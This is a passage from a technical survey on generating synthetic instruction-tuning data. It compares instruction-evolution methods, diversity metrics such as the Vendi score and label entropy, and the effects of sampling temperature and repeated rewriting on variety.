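The gains are large on maths, but the hand-written prompts did better on one general test. Some of the improvement comes from the four-step starting prompt rather than the revisions. In a separate GSM8K test with GPT-3.5 as the generator, Evol-Instruct scored 61.4, the starting prompt 62.7 and the revised prompt 64.4. The revision process used 6,120 extra calls regardless of dataset size, which added 44% to the cost of expanding 7,000 maths problems and 6% for 10,000 multi-turn conversations.

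The GSM8K score rose at first with the number of revision steps, then fell quickly after 12. Zeng and colleagues suggest that the prompt had accumulated superfluous text. The selection rule may also contribute, because a low failure rate doesn't mean that the rewrites are hard. A train question padded with irrelevant detail gets a normal answer and counts as a success. With 50 held-out instructions, a single failure also moves the rate by two points. Before expanding the whole dataset, a builder who uses this method should read some rewrites from several versions of the prompt and not simply take the last version.

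### Several paths from one seed, and several seeds in one task

In Evol-Instruct, each instruction has one successor per round, so if a poor rewrite passes the filter, all later rewrites in that chain build on it. *Tree-of-Evolution* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2025) lets each instruction branch. GPT-4o wrote up to three coding problems from each of 5,000 code snippets, then up to three successors to each new problem in each of the next two rounds. A full tree would hold 3 + 9 + 27 = 39 problems.

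Most trees don't fill up because branches stop when their problems score too low. Each problem's score is the sum of a model's rating of how challenging it is, from 1 to 10, and its embedding distance to the closest match among the hardest problems from other trees. Problems from the same tree are left out of this comparison because they come from one snippet and naturally resemble each other. The prompt for the next round includes the parent's scores as a target to beat. A branch ends if the new problem scores lower than its parent or falls outside the best few in its round. The final selection also skips problems that are too close to others from the same tree and round. It kept about 75,000 problems, or 15 per snippet.

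For the train question, the three children might be versions with a stop, a round trip and a timetable. If the judge rated the timetable version no harder than the seed, and it was no further than the seed from other trees' questions, it would gain nothing and could easily be dropped, while the round-trip version was expanded again.

Luo and colleagues compared their method with a version of Evol-Instruct for code and with OSS-Instruct, the snippet-based method of Wei and colleagues, using the same seeds, generator and 7-billion-parameter base model. On HumanEval+, which adds many more test cases to HumanEval, their method scored 80.5, compared with 77.4 for Evol-Instruct and 72.0 for OSS-Instruct. On MBPP+, a set of short Python tasks, the scores were 69.8, 64.8 and 61.9 in the same order. The scoring rule seems to explain only part of this advantage. Training only on problems that scored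 at least 10 gave 78.7 on HumanEval+, and training only on those below 10 gave 76.8, but using both gave 80.5, so the lower-scoring problems were still useful. Keeping more siblings from each tree improved results up to a point and then made them worse.

The method is slower than a single chain because it writes and scores problems it then discards. Luo and colleagues don't know whether it works outside code. They found that it doesn't need a commercial generator, since training on data from the open model Qwen2.5-72B gave a score of 82.3 on HumanEval+, compared with 80.5 for data from GPT-4o.

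When a generator rewrites a single task, it can add only what it comes up with itself. Genetic-Instruct, introduced by Somshubra Majumdar and colleagues, addresses this limitation with two operations borrowed from genetic algorithms. Mutation changes one task much as Evol-Instruct does, by tightening constraints, deepening the reasoning or widening the scope. In crossover, the generator is given five tasks and prompted to write a new one that merges elements of at least two.

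A weak crossover of the train question and the coat question would describe a train passenger wearing a discounted coat and ask both original questions. In a better one, the second answer depends on the first: "A train covers 60 km in 45 minutes. Its €80 tickets are 15% off if it averages less than 85 km/h. What does a ticket cost?" The train averages 80 km/h, so the discount applies and the ticket costs €68.

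Abed, Lukic and colleagues (2025), in *Increasing LLM Coding Capabilities through Diverse Synthetic Coding Tasks*, adapted the method for Python. For every new task, a model writes three solutions with tests, and a program runs them in isolation. The pipeline keeps the first solution that passes all its tests and discards the task if none does. Another model then checks that the code does what the task asks. After every 200,000 accepted tasks, the team mixes the accepted tasks with the seeds, and later prompts draw on both. The full dataset has nearly 800,000 items, so this mixing can have happened only about three times. Self-Instruct instead adds each accepted instruction to its pool immediately. Waiting longer keeps the prompts closer to the seeds, but Abed and colleagues report no test of other intervals.

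They fine-tuned phi-2, a model with 2.7 billion parameters, on samples of the dataset. Its HumanEval score rose from 45.7 to 54.3 with 5,000 items and to 56.1 with 25,000, so the first 5,000 gave most of the gain. Fine-tuning it on an existing set of LeetCode problems raised the score only to 47.6. CodeGemma-2B's score rose from 23.2 to 37.8 with 25,000 items. These results are for the whole pipeline, which also used contest problems, web documents and written-out reasoning, so they don't show how much crossover or mutation contributed.

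Another comparison, by Abed and colleagues, bears more directly on depth expansion. They drew 5,000 very similar items from the data before removing duplicates, and 5,000 varied items from the finished dataset. Training on the varied set gave a HumanEval score of 56.7, compared with 50.0 for the similar set. On MBPP the gap was only 1.5 points. So five versions of one train question are probably worth less than five questions with different solutions.

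### Smaller models as rewriters

Hui and colleagues found that seeds rewritten by smaller models usually made better training data than seeds rewritten by larger ones. They had models with about 8 billion and about 70 billion parameters rewrite the same seeds, and a separate 72-billion-parameter model answered all the rewrites so that only the instructions differed. Llama-3-8B, for example, scored 48.2 on HumanEval after training on the 8B model's rewrites and 43.9 after training on the 70B model's. But Llama-3.1-8B did slightly better on HumanEval with the 70B model's rewrites, scoring 51.2 against 48.8.

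According to Hui and colleagues, this result occurs because the larger model follows the rewriting prompt more closely and gives higher probability to its first choice of word, so its output varies less. In one example, the seed asked for three tips for staying healthy. The small model added two constraints, a lack of time for exercise and an inability to limit diet, while the larger model required only that the tips be feasible. The original Evol-Instruct prompt specifies one constraint, so part of the small model's advantage may come from adding more than the prompt specifies. A more demanding prompt might get the same result from the large model.

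Zeng and colleagues found the opposite. Replacing GPT-3.5 with GPT-4 as the rewriter raised their GSM8K score from 64.4 to 70.7. But the rewriter also appears to have written the answers, and better answers could account for the gain. The two results are consistent if a small model can write good questions but a strong one should answer them. Using a small model for the questions also costs less.

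### How many rounds to run

The rounds matter more with a small rewriter, because difficulty rises faster. The table shows the results of Hui and colleagues training Llama-3-8B on the data from each round. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as a required word count. The difficulty scores are another model's ratings of the rewritten general instructions, for which the seeds scored 27.6.

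| Rewriter | Round | Difficulty | IFEval | HumanEval | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1 | 66.4 | 35.5 | 48.2 | 63.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 | 77.6 | 36.8 | 48.8 | 64.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3 | 82.4 | 33.1 | 44.5 | 65.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 1 | 52.9 | 33.8 | 43.9 | 63.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 2 | 68.2 | 32.5 | 42.1 | 64.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 3 | 75.7 | 35.1 | 43.3 | 64.8 |

With the small rewriter, the third round lowered scores on instruction following and HumanEval, and nearly 70% of the general instructions had become "very hard". Maths scores kept improving, perhaps because the rewritten maths problems were less difficult, with a difficulty rating of 72.1 in round 3 against 82.4 for the general instructions. The large rewriter's instructions were not yet that difficult, and its third round did no comparable harm.

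Filtering can rescue part of an overcooked round. For this, Hui and colleagues adapted an earlier score that compares how well a model predicts the answer *A* with and without the question *Q*. Their version also divides by the model's loss on the question itself:

IC-IFD = *L*(*A*|*Q*) / (*L*(*Q*) × *L*(*A*))

*L* is the average loss, which is high for text that the model predicts poorly. Very convoluted questions have a high *L*(*Q*) and so score low. Training on the best-scoring quarter of the third round's general instructions gave 34.0 on IFEval, compared with 33.1 for the full round. But training on the unfiltered second round had given 36.8, so stopping there would have been better.

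Sun and colleagues end each chain of new problems when a model can no longer solve them, or after four rounds. The model tries to solve each problem and runs tests on its solution, a second model reviews the result, and the first gets up to three attempts at repair. If it still fails, the reviewer writes a simpler variant, keeps that if it proves solvable, and ends the chain. The share of new problems that pass falls with each round, and only 17% of the roughly 100,000 items in the finished dataset had passed three rounds. This test is much stricter than Evol-Instruct's, which had a 95% pass rate, but it also limits difficulty to what the solving model can manage.

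For general instructions and code, two rounds are a reasonable default, with a third for maths or for a rewriter that makes small changes. Stronger generators than those of 2024 may support more, so the builder should check after each round for two warning signs. One is items piling up at the top of the difficulty scale, and the other is a sharp rise in questions that the answering model gets wrong or answers differently each time. The earlier rounds are also worth keeping in the dataset, as *WizardLM* did. Zeng and colleagues found that adding the second and third rounds to the first kept raising the GSM8K score.

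### How to tell when a rewrite has become contrived

A contrived rewrite makes a problem look harder without requiring more thought to solve it. Zeng and colleagues collected examples by running their unrevised starting prompt on 200 maths problems. In one problem, about how many crackers a man called Nedy ate in a week, the rewrite added that he eats only after 5 pm, "while standing on one foot, blindfolded, and reciting the alphabet backward", which doesn't affect the number of crackers.

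The simplest check is to delete the new clause and solve the question again. Deleting the 5-minute stop raises the train's average from 80 to 90 km/h, so the clause affects the answer. Deleting a clause that says the train has blue seats leaves the answer the same. A model can run this check on a whole round by solving both versions of each question and flagging those with matching answers. Some flagged questions are still useful, since a few irrelevant facts teach a model to ignore them. The timetable version also has the same answer as the seed, but the solver has to subtract two times to get it. Flagged questions therefore need a second review, with a person checking at least a sample.

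Deletion won't catch a rewrite that contradicts itself. In another of Zeng and colleagues' examples, a man orders chicken for a restaurant at $3 per kilogram, and a later sentence puts the cost at $2 per kilogram. The generator's input already contained the contradiction, and the rewrite kept it while adding a "high-end restaurant" and "organic" chicken. In another chain, "7 times as many oranges" as 36 became 36 to the power of 7, and the next rewrite used that number. The facts are therefore worth checking between rounds, before later rewrites build on an error.

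Some rewrites give away the answer or stop asking a question. The rewrite of a problem about a discount on shoes stated the saving. A long problem about a dog-walker's weekly earnings became a list of dogs and a statement that he would earn $493.

Arbitrary rules are harder to detect because they do change the answer. In one case from Sun and colleagues, the seed task is to check whether a six-character code names a past programming contest. One rewrite adds a rule that the program should print "Special Case" if the contest number is a multiple of 7. The rewrite also requires the program to handle invalid input, although its second sentence guarantees that the input is valid. The rule about 7 would pass the deletion test. For such rules, a reviewer has to judge whether anyone setting the task would have a reason to include them. A train's stop and a discount on slow trains both have obvious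 reasons.

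## Measuring how varied the dataset is

The filters described so far compare one new example at a time with its parent or the pool. Judging the finished set requires metrics that cover all of it, and most of the common ones are computed from embeddings. In the formulas below, *n* is the number of items in the set, *x*ᵢ is the embedding of item *i* scaled to length 1, and cosine distance is 1 minus cosine similarity.

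### Average similarity and nearest neighbours

Mean pairwise cosine similarity is the average over all pairs of items, and a lower value means more variety:

mean similarity = 2 / (*n*(*n* − 1)) × Σ cos(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ), summed over all pairs with *i* < *j*

A set of 50,000 items has 1.25 billion pairs, so researchers often take a sample. Sun and colleagues used 1,000 items from each dataset. But one pass through the data is enough to compute the mean similarity over all pairs, which equals (|*s*|² − *n*) / (*n*(*n* − 1)), where *s* is the sum of the *n* embeddings.

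Mean cosine distance between items barely changes when a dataset contains many copies. Yang, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Data Diversity for Instruction Tuning*, built several sets of 10,000 instruction examples, including one with only 100 distinct items. Its mean distance was 0.634, the same as for 10,000 items drawn at random from the full source. If each distinct item appears 100 times, each example has 99 copies among the other 9,999, so fewer than 1% of pairs are copies, which is too few to change the average much.

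Distance to the nearest neighbour does respond to copies:

nearest-neighbour distance = (1/*n*) × Σ (1 − the highest cos(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ) over all *j* ≠ *i*)

Computing the average nearest-neighbour distance exactly requires comparing every item with every other, and Lingo and Chhajer expect builders to need approximate search above about 100,000 items. The average also doesn't distinguish mild duplication from severe, because an item with one exact copy and an item with 99 both contribute zero. It is a poor measure of variety across the whole set, since a thousand well-separated questions about trains could score as high as a thousand questions on ten topics. Yang, Nan and colleagues propose a compromise called NovelSum, which sums an item's distances to all the others, weighting the *j*-th nearest by 1/*j*. For most builders, the share of items with a neighbour above a similarity threshold such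 as 0.85 is easier to interpret, because they can read the examples it counts.

That share has to be calculated over the whole set. Suppose a set of 50,000 items is made up of groups of five rewrites of the same question, as nearly half of WizardLM's data may be. In a random sample of 1,000, only about 8% of the items would appear alongside another member of their group, so the sample would look almost free of repetition.

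### Label entropy and the Vendi score

Ecologists have a way of counting species that takes balance into account, and it carries over to topics. If a share *p*ₖ of the items has label *k*, the entropy is

*H* = −Σ *p*ₖ log *p*ₖ

and exp(*H*) is the effective number of labels. A thousand questions spread evenly over ten topics give 10. The lopsided set from the first section, with 910 train questions and ten on each of nine other topics, gives 1.65. Dividing *H* by the logarithm of the number of labels puts it on a scale from 0 to 1, on which the two sets score 1 and 0.22.

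Counting labels takes almost no computation, but assigning them usually takes a model call per item, and the result is only as good as the labels. Lingo and Chhajer let the generator name a category for each of its packaging ideas. It produced 707 different labels for 950 ideas, giving a normalised entropy of 0.978, close to the maximum of 1. Much of this apparent variety came from inconsistent naming, since ideas with the same label were clearly alike but many similar ideas had different labels. Writing a fixed list of labels before generation avoids this problem. Entropy also ignores how different the labels are, so items spread evenly over ten forms of transport score as high as items spread evenly over ten unrelated subjects. *SynAE* (2026), a framework for judging synthetic test data for software agents, measures diversity over attributes that the user chooses, such as the city and type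 of attraction in a travel request.

The Vendi score applies the same idea without labels. Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, start from a table *K* of the similarities between every pair of items, divide it by *n*, and compute its eigenvalues λ₁ to λₙ. Each eigenvalue measures how much of the set lies along one of *n* independent directions. They are never negative and add up to 1, so they can stand in for the shares of species:

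Vendi = exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ), with 0 log 0 counted as 0

Four items are enough to see how it works.

| Four items | Mean similarity | Eigenvalues of *K*/4 | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All identical | 1 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1 |
| Three copies and one unrelated item | 0.5 | 3/4, 1/4, 0, 0 | 1.75 |
| Two pairs of duplicates | 0.33 | 1/2, 1/2, 0, 0 | 2 |
| Four different items, every pair at 0.33 | 0.33 | 1/2, 1/6, 1/6, 1/6 | 3.46 |
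| All unrelated | 0 | 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 | 4 |

For the two pairs of duplicates, the entropy is −2 × (½ log ½) = log 2, so the Vendi score is exp(log 2) = 2. The next row has the same mean similarity but no duplicates, and its Vendi score is much higher. *Effective Synthetic Data Curation Requires Group-Level Signals* (2026) describes this sensitivity to tight clusters of near-duplicates as the score's advantage over a mean. Friedman and Dieng found a real case among models that generate molecules. One model ranked among the most diverse by average similarity but last by Vendi score, because its output contained groups of identical or nearly identical molecules.

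Computing the eigenvalues of an *n* × *n* table takes time proportional to *n*³. If each embedding has *d* numbers, a smaller *d* × *d* table has the same non-zero eigenvalues, and the time falls to roughly *d*²*n*. For 50,000 items with 1,536 numbers each, this reduces the computation to about a thousandth. *Dataset Diversity Metrics and Impact on Classification Models* (2026) instead computed the score on a 10% sample that kept the class proportions.

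The smaller table also limits the score to at most *d*, however large the dataset is. Actual scores are far lower. *Prismatic Synthesis* (Jung, Han and colleagues, 2025) measured sets of 10,000 synthetic maths problems and got scores of 22 and 24. Texts from one domain all resemble each other somewhat, which puts a large share of the total into a single eigenvalue and lowers the score, so these results don't mean that the sets contain only about two dozen distinct problems.

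Copying a whole dataset a hundred times leaves its Vendi score unchanged, so the score should be reported with the share of near-duplicates. Friedman and Dieng also warn that random noise scores high. The score depends on how similarity is measured. When they compared captions by overlapping words, captions by five people scored 4.88 out of 5 even though they all described the same picture.

### Counting clusters

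Lingo and Chhajer's results show that a single cluster count can be a poor measure of variety, though it seems the most natural one because it suggests how many kinds of thing the dataset contains. They used HDBSCAN, a program that finds dense groups of points, leaves isolated ones unassigned, and requires the researcher to choose a minimum cluster size. They compared naive prompting, which repeats one bare prompt, with their full method, which rejects near-duplicates and adjusts the prompt to what the pool already holds.

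| Minimum cluster size | Clusters, full method | Clusters, naive prompting |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 19.7 | 32.7 |
| 5 | 17.7 | 11.0 |
| 7 | 11.7 | 8.0 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 4.3 |

The full method produces more clusters than naive prompting when the minimum cluster size is 5, 7 or 10. When the minimum is 3, naive prompting produces far more, probably because its repetitive output breaks up into many small groups, as Lingo and Chhajer suggest. At that size, three rewordings of one idea are enough to make a cluster. An idea unlike any other belongs to no cluster, so a set of a thousand unrelated ideas might have none.

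The counts also vary from run to run. At size 5, three runs of naive prompting with different random seeds gave 2, 14 and 17 clusters, and three runs of the full method gave 18, 18 and 17. A single run of each could have given 18 against 2 or 17 against 17. The full method's consistency is better evidence for it than its average. Adding data can also lower the count, since new items may join two clusters into one. In a version that only removed near-duplicates, the count went from 5 after 50 batches to 2 after 100 and 9 after 200.

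Finding dense groups requires a neighbour search, so on a large dataset it takes about as much computation as nearest-neighbour distance. *K*-means needs less, but the researcher fixes the number of clusters in advance, so the count is meaningless as a measure of variety. How evenly the items fill the clusters is still informative, and the entropy formula measures this. *Linguistic and Argument Diversity in Synthetic Data for Function-Calling Agents* (2026) applies the formula to clusters from a density-based method and treats each isolated item as its own cluster, so unusual examples add to the score. The method still needs a distance setting, and the paper uses 0.3 for whole queries and 0.5 for the values inside them.

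### The embedding model can reverse a ranking

Yang, Nan and colleagues found that random selections from the same source had a mean cosine distance of 0.634 with embeddings from LLaMA-3-8B and 0.230 with embeddings from Qwen-2.5-7B. A distance therefore means very little unless the embedding model is also reported. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) makes the same point about the Vendi score and compares systems only under a single embedding model.

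Even when a single embedding model is used throughout, the choice of model can change which dataset looks more varied. With the LLaMA embeddings, 10,000 examples from Alpaca were more spread out than 10,000 from WizardLM (0.605 against 0.578), but with the Qwen embeddings they were less spread out (0.189 against 0.211). The Vendi score was higher for WizardLM with both models. However, the version that Yang, Nan and colleagues computed runs into the millions for 10,000 items, so it is not an effective number of distinct items.

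Lingo and Chhajer saw a similar reversal. They scored each batch by how far its ideas lay from earlier ones and how surprising the generator had rated them, then measured the share of the first batch's score that remained in the last. With the 1,536-dimensional OpenAI embeddings that the method used, the full method came first, keeping 28.5% against 27.0% for naive prompting. With MiniLM, a smaller independent model, naive prompting came first, with 32.7% against 28.7%. The lowest-ranked version was the same under both. Large differences may survive a change of embedding model, but a gap of a point or two on one run isn't enough to rank methods.

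### Changes of topic and changes of reasoning

The embedding of a word problem mostly reflects its story, which also weakened the persona comparison by Ge and colleagues. The train question and the glacier question share almost no vocabulary, but both are solved by dividing a distance by a time. The round-trip version is still about a train but needs a different method. An embedding will probably put the first pair far apart and the second pair close together, while a useful measure of variety in a maths dataset would do the opposite.

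Jung and colleagues had one model write two sets of 100,000 maths problems. One set grew from 10,000 seed problems and only 100 personas, so it had many methods but few settings. The other grew from 100 seeds and 10,000 personas. On samples of 10,000, the persona-rich set had the higher embedding-based Vendi score, 24.5 to 22.0. On samples of 50,000, the gap shrank to 31.2 against 30.8, within the variation between runs. Models trained on the seed-rich set were still much better. Persona data can therefore look varied on the usual measures while repeating a small set of solutions.

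Three kinds of measure capture variety in the reasoning that problems require. The simplest is the entropy of skill labels. A model labels each problem with the skills it needs, such as "combine two rates" or "work backwards from a total", and these labels should again come from a fixed list.

A second approach compares solutions. *R-Diverse* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) has a model turn each question into a short Python function, with the numbers as inputs and neutral variable names, and then embeds the code. The train and glacier questions both become a function that divides one input by another, while the round-trip question becomes a longer function. The evidence for the method comes from a system in which one model writes questions and another learns from them. Over successive rounds, a penalty based on shared words kept falling, which suggested growing variety, but the solution code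 within each round became more similar. The method needs an extra model call per item. Li and colleagues acknowledge that it may not carry over to tasks that are hard to write as code, which would include writing a condolence letter.

Jung and colleagues' own measure, G-Vendi, uses each example's gradient, the direction in which training on that example would push a small model's weights. Examples that teach the model the same thing have similar gradients. They compress each gradient to 1,024 numbers and compute the Vendi score of the results. G-Vendi scored the seed-rich set higher at both sizes, 63 against 52 and 104 against 88. It needs the answers as well as the questions, and a forward and backward pass through the small model for every item, which is practical with half a billion parameters. Unlike a skill list, a low score doesn't show which skills are missing.

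A dataset can cover every topic and skill at a single level of difficulty, so difficulty should be measured separately. Sun and colleagues reported human difficulty ratings separately from similarity. *Reasoning-Driven Synthetic Data Generation and Evaluation* (2026) mixes synthetic and real examples before scoring their complexity, so that both are on one scale. Difficulty can also be estimated by having a model answer each question several times and recording the share of answers that agree. *R-Diverse* uses this share to guide its question writer. Low agreement can also mean that a question is flawed rather than hard, so someone should read a sample of the hardest questions.

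### What to report

Four measures cover most of what a builder needs, and none of them can replace another.

| Measure | Computed on | What it picks up |
|---|---|---|
| Share of items with a neighbour above a stated threshold | The whole set | Rewording and reused templates |
| Vendi score | Samples of equal size | Overall spread of subject and wording |
| Entropy of topic labels and of skill labels, from fixed lists | The whole set, or a large sample | Lopsided topics and narrow reasoning |
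| Distribution of difficulty | A sample mixed with human-written items | A set that sits at one level |

A report can omit cluster counts unless they are consistent across several settings and runs. Mean similarity adds little information beyond the Vendi score, but is worth including when earlier work in the domain used it.

Each diversity measurement should be reported beside the same measurement on a human-written dataset. *TREESYNTH* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports a mean similarity of 0.40 for the human-written training questions in GSM8K and 0.16 for those in MATH, which come from competitions. Repeated sampling from a model with a fixed prompt gave 0.45 in the style of GSM8K and 0.29 in the style of MATH. The MATH-style questions were much more repetitive than the human problems they imitate, which the 0.29 alone would not show. The reference set should therefore come from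 the same domain and have items of similar length.

*TREESYNTH*, which splits a domain into a tree of ever narrower subtopics and generates examples for each, reached 0.35 and 0.12, below both human sets. This may reflect real breadth, but questions that have drifted out of the domain also lower the average. Checking the items farthest from any human example can help show whether this has happened.

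If the seeds are the only human-written examples, the builder can compare their Vendi score with the scores of many random samples of the same size from the generated data (175 examples each for the Self-Instruct seeds). The builder should report the embedding model, the sample size, the threshold and the text that was embedded, because embedding questions alone and embedding questions with answers can give different rankings. Repeating the measurements with a second embedding model takes little compute, and if two datasets swap places in the ranking, it is fair to conclude that the measure can't separate them.

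## Why a model repeats itself, and how to prevent it

A language model writes one word, or part of a word, at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next word, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. Sending the same prompt in 200 separate conversations therefore produces 200 draws from the same probabilities.

If a model has a 1% chance of writing a particular question about enzymes each time it writes an exam question, that question will appear about ten times in 1,000. A question with a 1 in 10,000 chance has only about a 10% chance of appearing at all in those 1,000. The 200th batch is as varied on its own as the first, because the model hasn't changed. But by then the pool already holds most of what the model is likely to write, so each new batch adds less.

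In the 200-batch test described in the first section, Lingo and Chhajer found that 34% of late exam questions on introductory biology and computer science repeated early ones, compared with 8.4% of creative writing prompts and 4% of packaging ideas. Each figure comes from one run. Three runs on packaging averaged 5.6%, with a standard deviation of 2 points, so the difference between packaging and writing prompts may be partly chance. The exam questions clearly repeat more, probably because an introductory syllabus contains a limited number of things to ask about. Repetition also varied by generator. When the pipeline rejected near-duplicates, it threw out 5.7% of the packaging ideas from GPT-5 mini and 30.1% of those from Claude Haiku 4.5.

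Some of this repetition comes from post-training, when developers take a base model, which has only learned to predict text, and train it to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) compared base models with their post-trained versions on texts about climate change. The base models wrote the most varied texts, and larger post-trained models were less varied than smaller ones. This fits the finding by Hui and colleagues that smaller models often make better rewriters. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) attributes the loss of variety to "typicality bias", the tendency of people who rate answers during post-training to prefer familiar text. *PRISM* (2026) points out that the loss lies partly in the model's learned weights, so changing how the software draws words can't fully restore variety.

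### What temperature changes

Temperature is the usual setting for adding randomness. It flattens or sharpens the probabilities before the draw. If *z*ᵢ is the model's raw score for word *i*, the probability of that word at temperature *T* is

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*), summed over all words *j*

Sampling at temperature 1 uses the model's own probabilities. Temperature 2 replaces each probability with its square root, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose a model writing a speed question gives "train" 90%, "bus" 9% and "glacier" 1% as the moving object. At temperature 2 these become 70%, 22% and 7%.

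The glacier is now about seven times as likely, but the higher temperature also flattens the probabilities for every other word in the question. Suppose the question has 30 words, and at each position the right word has a 99% chance and a single wrong word has 1%. At temperature 1, the whole question comes out right 74% of the time. At temperature 2, the chance of getting each word right drops to 91%, and the chance of getting the whole question right drops to 6%. Raising the temperature will usually spoil the text before it makes rare ideas common.

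At ordinary temperature settings, sampling mostly varies words that are about equally likely, such as "travels" and "covers". The subject of the question may depend on one word to which the model gives a very high probability, so the model almost always picks that word. This is why temperature tends to change wording more than ideas.

How much a higher temperature increases variety depends on the model. *Modeling the human lexicon under temperature variations* (2026) tested word associations by repeating each request 100 times. At temperature 2, Mistral 7B averaged 33.8 different answers and Llama 8B 27.5, compared with 38.4 for people. Qwen 32B averaged only 2.6, because its first choice had such a high score that even this temperature barely lowered its probability. The extra answers from the smaller models were also less typical of what people say. *AI Brown and AI Koditex* (2025) measured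 vocabulary in longer texts and found it at least as rich at temperature 1 as at 0 in every case but one.

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, raised the temperature as high as 2 and added min-p, a rule that discards words much less likely than the top choice. Each model answered 100 open-ended requests 50 times, and 61.2% of the pairs of answers still had a cosine similarity above 0.8. This is weak evidence about temperature alone, because min-p removes unlikely words and so may remove rare ideas too. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, add that the human evaluations collected by min-p's developers show no gain in diversity over ordinary sampling.

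Lingo and Chhajer state that temperature changes wording without changing ideas, but they could not test this because the interface to GPT-5 mini had no temperature setting. Where the setting exists, temperature 1 is a sensible choice, and the builder should judge its effect by counting different ideas. Changing the language a model reasons in may add as much variety as raising the temperature, with less damage to the output. In *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026), mixing several reasoning languages at temperature 1 gave about as much variety as reasoning in English at temperature 2.

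### When a model rewrites its own output

In depth expansion, each rewrite starts from the last one, so the model gets a new input each time, but the chain can still repeat itself. The 300-step experiment by Gurkan and colleagues from the first section covered 150 chains, one for each combination of 50 differently worded instructions and three starting programs. The 87% of chains that mostly revisited earlier structures each had fewer than 20 structural forms, meaning arrangements of conditions, loops and sequences. The median across all chains was about 10, while random replacement produced about 143.

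Most chains stopped producing new programs after 50 to 100 steps, and they often looped between two versions. The instruction's wording had a very large effect. Gurkan and colleagues picked four of the 50 instructions and ran each another 30 times with Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, a small Google model.

| Instruction | Different programs in 300 steps | Structural forms |
|---|---|---|
| "Generate a program that includes exploratory modifications." | 269 | 140 |
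| "Create a program with minor but meaningful modifications." | 52 | 6 |
| "Produce a program that has been slightly restructured." | 44 | 16 |
| "Generate a program with a small mutation applied." | 52 | 1.7 |
| Random replacement, no language model | about 270 | about 143 |

Three of these instructions call for a small change, such as swapping LEFT for RIGHT, so the outputs may converge partly because the model is following instructions. That can't be the whole explanation, because other instructions with nearly the same meaning gave very different results, and the researchers found the outcome hard to predict. Evol-Instruct's depth prompts also call for small changes, since they tightly limit the number of added words.

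The choice of model mattered as well. Claude Sonnet 4 produced as few as six programs and a single form in 300 steps, while GPT-5 mini produced up to 301 programs and 225 forms with reasoning turned on, meaning that it worked through intermediate steps before answering. Both models tested with and without reasoning gave more variety with it. However, each model ran only one chain per instruction, so these results are weak evidence for how the models rank.

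The experiment used a small language with 17 building blocks, and a richer language might give the model more room to vary its output. It also accepted every valid change, whereas dataset builders normally filter them. *SyntheticHLS* (Abi-Karam, Zhou and Hao, 2026) used more realistic conditions, with programs that a tool turns into chip designs. At each step the generator wrote several candidates, and the pipeline kept the one that scored best on a chosen target, such as the number of functions. The finished designs covered a much broader range than designs written from a single prompt. The comparison didn't include rewriting without selection, so it shows that a chain of rewrites can widen a dataset but not that selection was the reason.

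In *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) had models rephrase a sentence repeatedly, with each step depending only on the one before (hence "Markovian"). When the models always chose the most probable word, the chains soon fell into short loops. Qwen2.5-7B, for example, switched back and forth between "We begin with a prologue" and "We start with a prologue". When GPT-4o mini drew words at random from its probabilities, it produced on average between 104 and 163 different sentences in 500 steps, depending on the kind of text. In at least two thirds of the chains, the last 50 steps still contained a sentence that was new to the chain. However, any change of wording counted as a new sentence, and the task was to keep the meaning. Alternating between two prompts or two models produced more different sentences but did not end the repeats.

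Even within four rounds of depth expansion, a model may make only superficial changes. Dataset builders can catch rewrites that return to an earlier version by comparing each one with all its ancestors, not only its parent. It also helps to try several instructions on a hundred seeds and count the different solutions before expanding the whole set.

### Repetition that the penalty doesn't see

A pipeline that rewards variety can still lose it. This happened in R-Zero, the self-play system from the previous section, where a penalty for shared words fell while the solutions grew more alike. In R-Zero, one model writes questions that a second model answers correctly about half the time, and the second model learns from them. Li and colleagues, who built R-Diverse as a replacement, call the result a "diversity illusion" and trace it to two faults in the penalty. It compares questions only within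 the current batch, so the first model can recycle questions from earlier rounds. It also counts only shared words, so it misses questions that share a method but are worded differently.

GPT-4o judged whether each new question was equivalent to any of its three closest earlier ones. In R-Zero, the share of these repeats rose from 71% to 84% over the rounds. R-Diverse stores every accepted question as the code of its solution and lowers the question-writing model's reward when a new question is too similar to any stored question or to the stored questions on average. Its share of repeats fell from 59% to 53%.

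A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 42.6 on seven maths benchmarks before self-play. Under R-Zero, its average rose to 49.1 after three rounds but fell back to 42.9 after five. Under R-Diverse, it kept rising, to 52.6. When Li and colleagues removed the memory of earlier rounds, the final score fell by 3.0 points, and when they went back to comparing words, it fell by 2.1. A dataset builder who prompts a fixed model has no reward to adjust, but a filter that checks only the current batch or only the wording has equivalent faults.

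### Whether a second model helps

Adding a second model may do little to reduce repetition, because different models often give similar answers. Jiang and colleagues gave the same 100 requests to 25 models and found that the average similarity between answers from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Asked for a motto for a social media page about success, two versions of Qwen both wrote "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself." Answers to a request for a metaphor about time fell into two main groups, one in which time is a river and a smaller one in which it is a weaver.

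These figures overstate how alike the ideas are. Jiang and colleagues compared them with pairs of answers to unrelated requests, which share neither topic nor format and have a similarity of about 0.11. Schaeffer and colleagues made a stricter comparison using the same models' answers. They paired answers to one request that express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Those pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of them exceeded 0.8. Ordinary pairs of answers exceed 0.8 two to three times as often, so some convergence remains. Nobody has yet measured how similar a comparable set of human answers would be, and people have also long described time as a river.

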